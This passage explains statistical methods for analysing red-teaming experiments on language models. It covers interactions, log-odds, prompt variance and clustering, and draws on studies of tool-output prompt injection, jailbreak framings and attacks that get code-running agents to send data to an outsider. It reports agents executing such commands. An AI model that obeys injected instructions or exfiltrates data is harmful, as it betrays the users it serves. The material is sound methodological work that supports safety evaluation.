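- *u* is the item's own effect. It is the same for every attack and model tested on that item, and the model assumes that its values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance *σ*².

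Researchers can test for an interaction by fitting a statistical model with and without it and checking whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to test properties of the instructions given to attackers. Its formula lets average success vary by risk domain, attack template and target model but includes no interactions, so the test can show that a property matters on average, but not that it matters more in one domain.

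A drawback of log-odds is that a success rate of 0% corresponds to minus infinity. For example, two of the models in Syed and Yasaei's study never followed an instruction in a tool's output, in 72 runs each. Bayesian models avoid infinite estimates by starting from a mild assumption that very large effects are unlikely.

Syed and Yasaei's main result is an interaction between model type and where the instruction appears. Moving instructions from the user's message to the tool text lowered the success rate from 52.5% to 40.9% for tool-trained models and from 77.7% to 41.9% for general-purpose models. The drop was 24 points larger for the general-purpose models. In log-odds, the fitted interaction is 1.71, compared with 1.11 from the pooled percentages. The fitted value is larger because it compares results on the same case and model, while pooling averages over easy and hard cases, which shrinks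 differences in log-odds.

The number of models limits how far such a result generalises. *ASCII Attack* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that present harmful requests as artistic critique, collected 43,113 responses from 11 models. The framing raised the log-odds of success by 0.99. The standard error was 0.025 when the analysis treated the 11 models as the only ones of interest. Adding a random slope, which lets the framing's effect vary from model to model, raised the standard error to 0.47, and the 95% interval then ran from −0.02 to 2.06. If the effect follows a bell curve across models, the estimates imply that the framing would make jailbreaks less likely to succeed on about one model in five.

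When Syed and Yasaei added a random slope, their estimate fell to 1.45 but its interval (1.32 to 1.58) got no wider, which is surprising with only ten models. A simpler calculation that treats each model as one observation gives the 24-point gap an interval of about −3 to 51 points. The interaction is large on the models tested, but it's weak evidence about tool-trained models in general.

### Percentages against log-odds

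Raising a success rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. The same multiplication raises a 50% rate to 69%. The log-odds rise by 0.81 in both cases, but the first rate rises by 10 percentage points and the second by 19. Comparing percentages would therefore show an interaction that a logistic model would not.

A gap can also be the same in percentage points but differ in log-odds. In the invented table, medicine and finance differ by 4 points under both attacks, but on model M that gap is 0.17 in log-odds under attack A and 0.38 under attack B.

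*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested four models that accept text and images, using 363 pairs of harmful prompts. Each pair had one version with an image and one with text only. Switching from the image version to the text-only version changed the success rates as follows.

| Model | With image | Text only | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
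| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 14% | +7 | +0.77 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | −13 | −0.55 |

Qwen's change is almost twice as large as Claude's in percentage points, but smaller in log-odds. The changes are in opposite directions on both scales, so no change of scale can remove this interaction.

Reversals like this are therefore the safest interactions to report. For other interactions, percentage points show how many more decisions an attacker can corrupt, while log-odds show whether the effect is larger than expected from the different starting rates. Publishing the rate in every cell lets readers calculate both.

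### How much depends on the choice of prompts

Van Doren and Ford had 17 annotators rate the models' responses for harm, and fitted a logistic model with random effects for prompts and annotators. The estimated variances were 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for annotators. A logistic model also assumes a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, for the remaining chance variation. The share that belongs to prompts is

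3.67 / (3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29) = 0.50.

Differences between prompts therefore account for about half of the variance that the main factors leave unexplained. If an average prompt succeeds 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation less effective would succeed about 4% of the time, and one that is one standard deviation more effective would succeed about 63% of the time.

The calculation leaves out differences between models, so the share doesn't show that prompts matter more than models. On the same scale, the average log-odds of the four models have a variance of about 3.0, close to the 3.67 for prompts. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, ran the same prompts on four newer models and concluded that the prompt accounts for more variation than the model. Their published estimates support this, with a variance of about 3.0 for prompts and 1.1 for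 models, but one much weaker model in the set could change the result.

Comparing attacks on only a few prompts is unreliable because success rates vary between prompts. Suppose two equally strong attacks both succeed about half the time, and researchers test each on its own 20 prompts. If prompts vary as much as in the 2025 study, the two measured rates will differ by more than about 19 percentage points in 5% of comparisons. This is true even if every prompt's success rate is measured perfectly, so collecting more responses to the same prompts wouldn't help. With 200 prompts per attack, the threshold falls to about 6 points.

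Van Doren and Ford's comparisons between models are much more precise than their comparisons between attack strategies, because all four models received the same prompts but each prompt used only one strategy. The standard errors are 0.07 to 0.08 for differences between models and 0.41 to 0.80 for strategies. The paper lists role play, refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective strategies, but of these three, only role play differed clearly from the baseline strategy of adding noise or distractions.

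Even the standard errors for language models are probably too small, because each response received about 16 ratings and the statistical model has no term for individual responses.

### Grouping by vulnerability profile

Grouping by vulnerability profile doesn't require researchers to name the groups in advance. They calculate the distance between every two profiles, and a clustering program puts nearby profiles together. The silhouette score measures how well separated the resulting groups are. For one profile,

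*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the profile sits well inside its group, 0 means that it lies on the border, and a negative score means that another group would suit it better. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all profiles.

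The profiles of models M, N and P in the invented example each contain four success rates. The straight-line distance is 14 between M and N, 100 between M and P, and 93 between N and P. With M and N in one group and P alone in another, *s* is (100 − 14) / 100 = 0.86 for M and 0.85 for N. P scores 0 by convention because it is alone in its group, so the average over the three models is 0.57.

A high score doesn't prove that groups exist. Nine success rates spaced evenly from 0% to 100% form no natural groups, but splitting them into the lowest four and the highest five still gives a score of 0.54. Clustering programs usually return groups even when the data contain none. As with correlations between profiles, a claim about patterns also requires subtracting the main effects first.

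### Nine cells and a faulty judge

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) applied this method to attacks on agents that run code. Saban works at Patronus AI, which evaluates AI systems. In 630 runs, Saban used three families of attack to try to make three models send data to an outsider. For each of the nine combinations of attack family and model, the table shows how often a language model judged the attack successful and how often the agent executed a network command.

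| Attack family | Model | Judged successful | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 0% |
| Cognitive load | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 0% |
| Split action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| Split action | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 92% |
| Split action | GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 98% |
| Both combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 13% |
| Both combined | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 70% |
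| Both combined | GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 58% |

Saban grouped the nine cells by these two percentages. Dividing them into three groups gave the highest silhouette score, 0.71, compared with 0.46 for two groups and 0.62 for four. The three groups were the three cognitive-load cells, the other two Sonnet cells, and the other four GPT cells.

The first group exists because the judge misclassified runs. Under cognitive load, the agents described the malicious script or wrote it out as a dry run but never ran it, yet the judge counted most of these runs as successes. The judged success rate was 73 to 100 points higher than the real one. Saban labels the group a failure of the evaluation, not of the models. Going by the judge's verdicts alone, cognitive load would have seemed the most dangerous of the three attacks.

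The judge also undercounted successes. It recorded none for Sonnet under split action, although Sonnet executed a network command in 9 of 30 runs. Saban describes Sonnet's group as showing selective refusal, which fits the other 21 runs.

Regrouping the cells by executed commands alone changes the result. Two groups score 0.71, with the four GPT cells from the last two families in one and the remaining five cells in the other. Saban's three groups score 0.60. A different set of three, which separates GPT cells with very high rates from those with moderately high ones, scores 0.69. With nine cells, such small differences can't establish how many groups there are. The execution data still show a large interaction, though. All three models resist cognitive load, but under split action the two GPT models have failure rates at least 62 points higher than Sonnet's.

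Saban also grouped 1,253 ordinary test questions by which of 18 models failed them, and this larger table shows how missing results can distort a score. More than half of its entries were missing because 12 models had no results on three of the six benchmarks. Filling each gap with the model's average gave 25 groups and a score of 0.12, while filling the gaps with zeros gave 10 groups and a score of 0.77. The higher score may partly reflect which results were missing, since all questions from the same benchmark have the same gaps.

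### Checks on a claimed cluster

Each of the following checks can fail, and the last column gives the result that would count against the cluster.

| Check | What researchers do | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the results many times, keeping the average rates, and repeat the whole analysis each time | Shuffled data often score as high as the real data |
| Left-out model or domain | Find the cluster without one model or domain, then predict that one's failures | Predictions are no better than those from average rates |
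| Equal budgets | Give every attack the same number of tries | The gap disappears or reverses |
| Second judge | Rescore every response with a different judge, or by what the agent did | Cells change groups, or the ranking of attacks changes |
| New items | Repeat the comparison on items written after the claim | The effect is much smaller, with an interval that excludes the original size |

Saban shuffled each model's results on the ordinary questions 1,000 times, and no shuffle scored as high as the real data. But the test kept the original groups instead of finding new ones for each shuffle, which favours the real data. Shuffling also removed the pattern of some questions being hard for every model, so uneven difficulty could have produced much of the result. Saban didn't report a shuffle test for the nine attack cells.

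Leaving out one model is a stricter test when its close relatives are left out too. In Saban's data, the results of the most similar remaining model predicted which groups of questions a left-out model would mostly fail. These predictions scored 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A majority vote of the remaining models scored 0.74, so much of the predictability came from questions that are hard for most models. The 18 models also include relatives such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In Syed and Yasaei's comparison, removing the two GPT-OSS models, which are from one family, cuts the gap between tool-trained and general-purpose models from 24 points to about 14.

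Testing in another language or on another test set can reveal limits that testing more models doesn't. Ford and colleagues had the same prompts translated into Mexican Spanish. In English, the odds of success were about three times as high for role play as for adding noise. In Spanish, they were only 1.5 times as high, and the interval included no difference. Pixtral Large was more vulnerable than Qwen Omni in English (50.5% against 31.2%) but slightly less vulnerable in Spanish (32.0% against 35.6%). Different annotators rated the two languages, but this couldn't have reversed the order of the models if each panel was equally strict with all of them.

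Syed and Yasaei ran their ten models on 379 cases from MCPTox, an older collection of attacks through tool descriptions. The models' ranks on the two sets correlated at 0.62, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.87. This correlation supports the claim that some models are generally weaker against such attacks. It doesn't test the interaction, because it covers only attacks that put the instruction in the tool text.

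Failing to find a cluster on new items isn't evidence against it if the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test can show whether the data rule out an effect larger than a stated size. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) uses such tests in a study of how often models with web search cite or use pages that an attacker controls. The data ruled out a twofold change in the odds from the choice of model or the tone of the prompt, but not necessarily smaller changes. Doubling the odds raises a success rate of 50% to 67%, so a difference of 10 points could still exist. Researchers who claim a cluster should therefore state, before testing new items, how small the effect would have to be for them to give up the claim.
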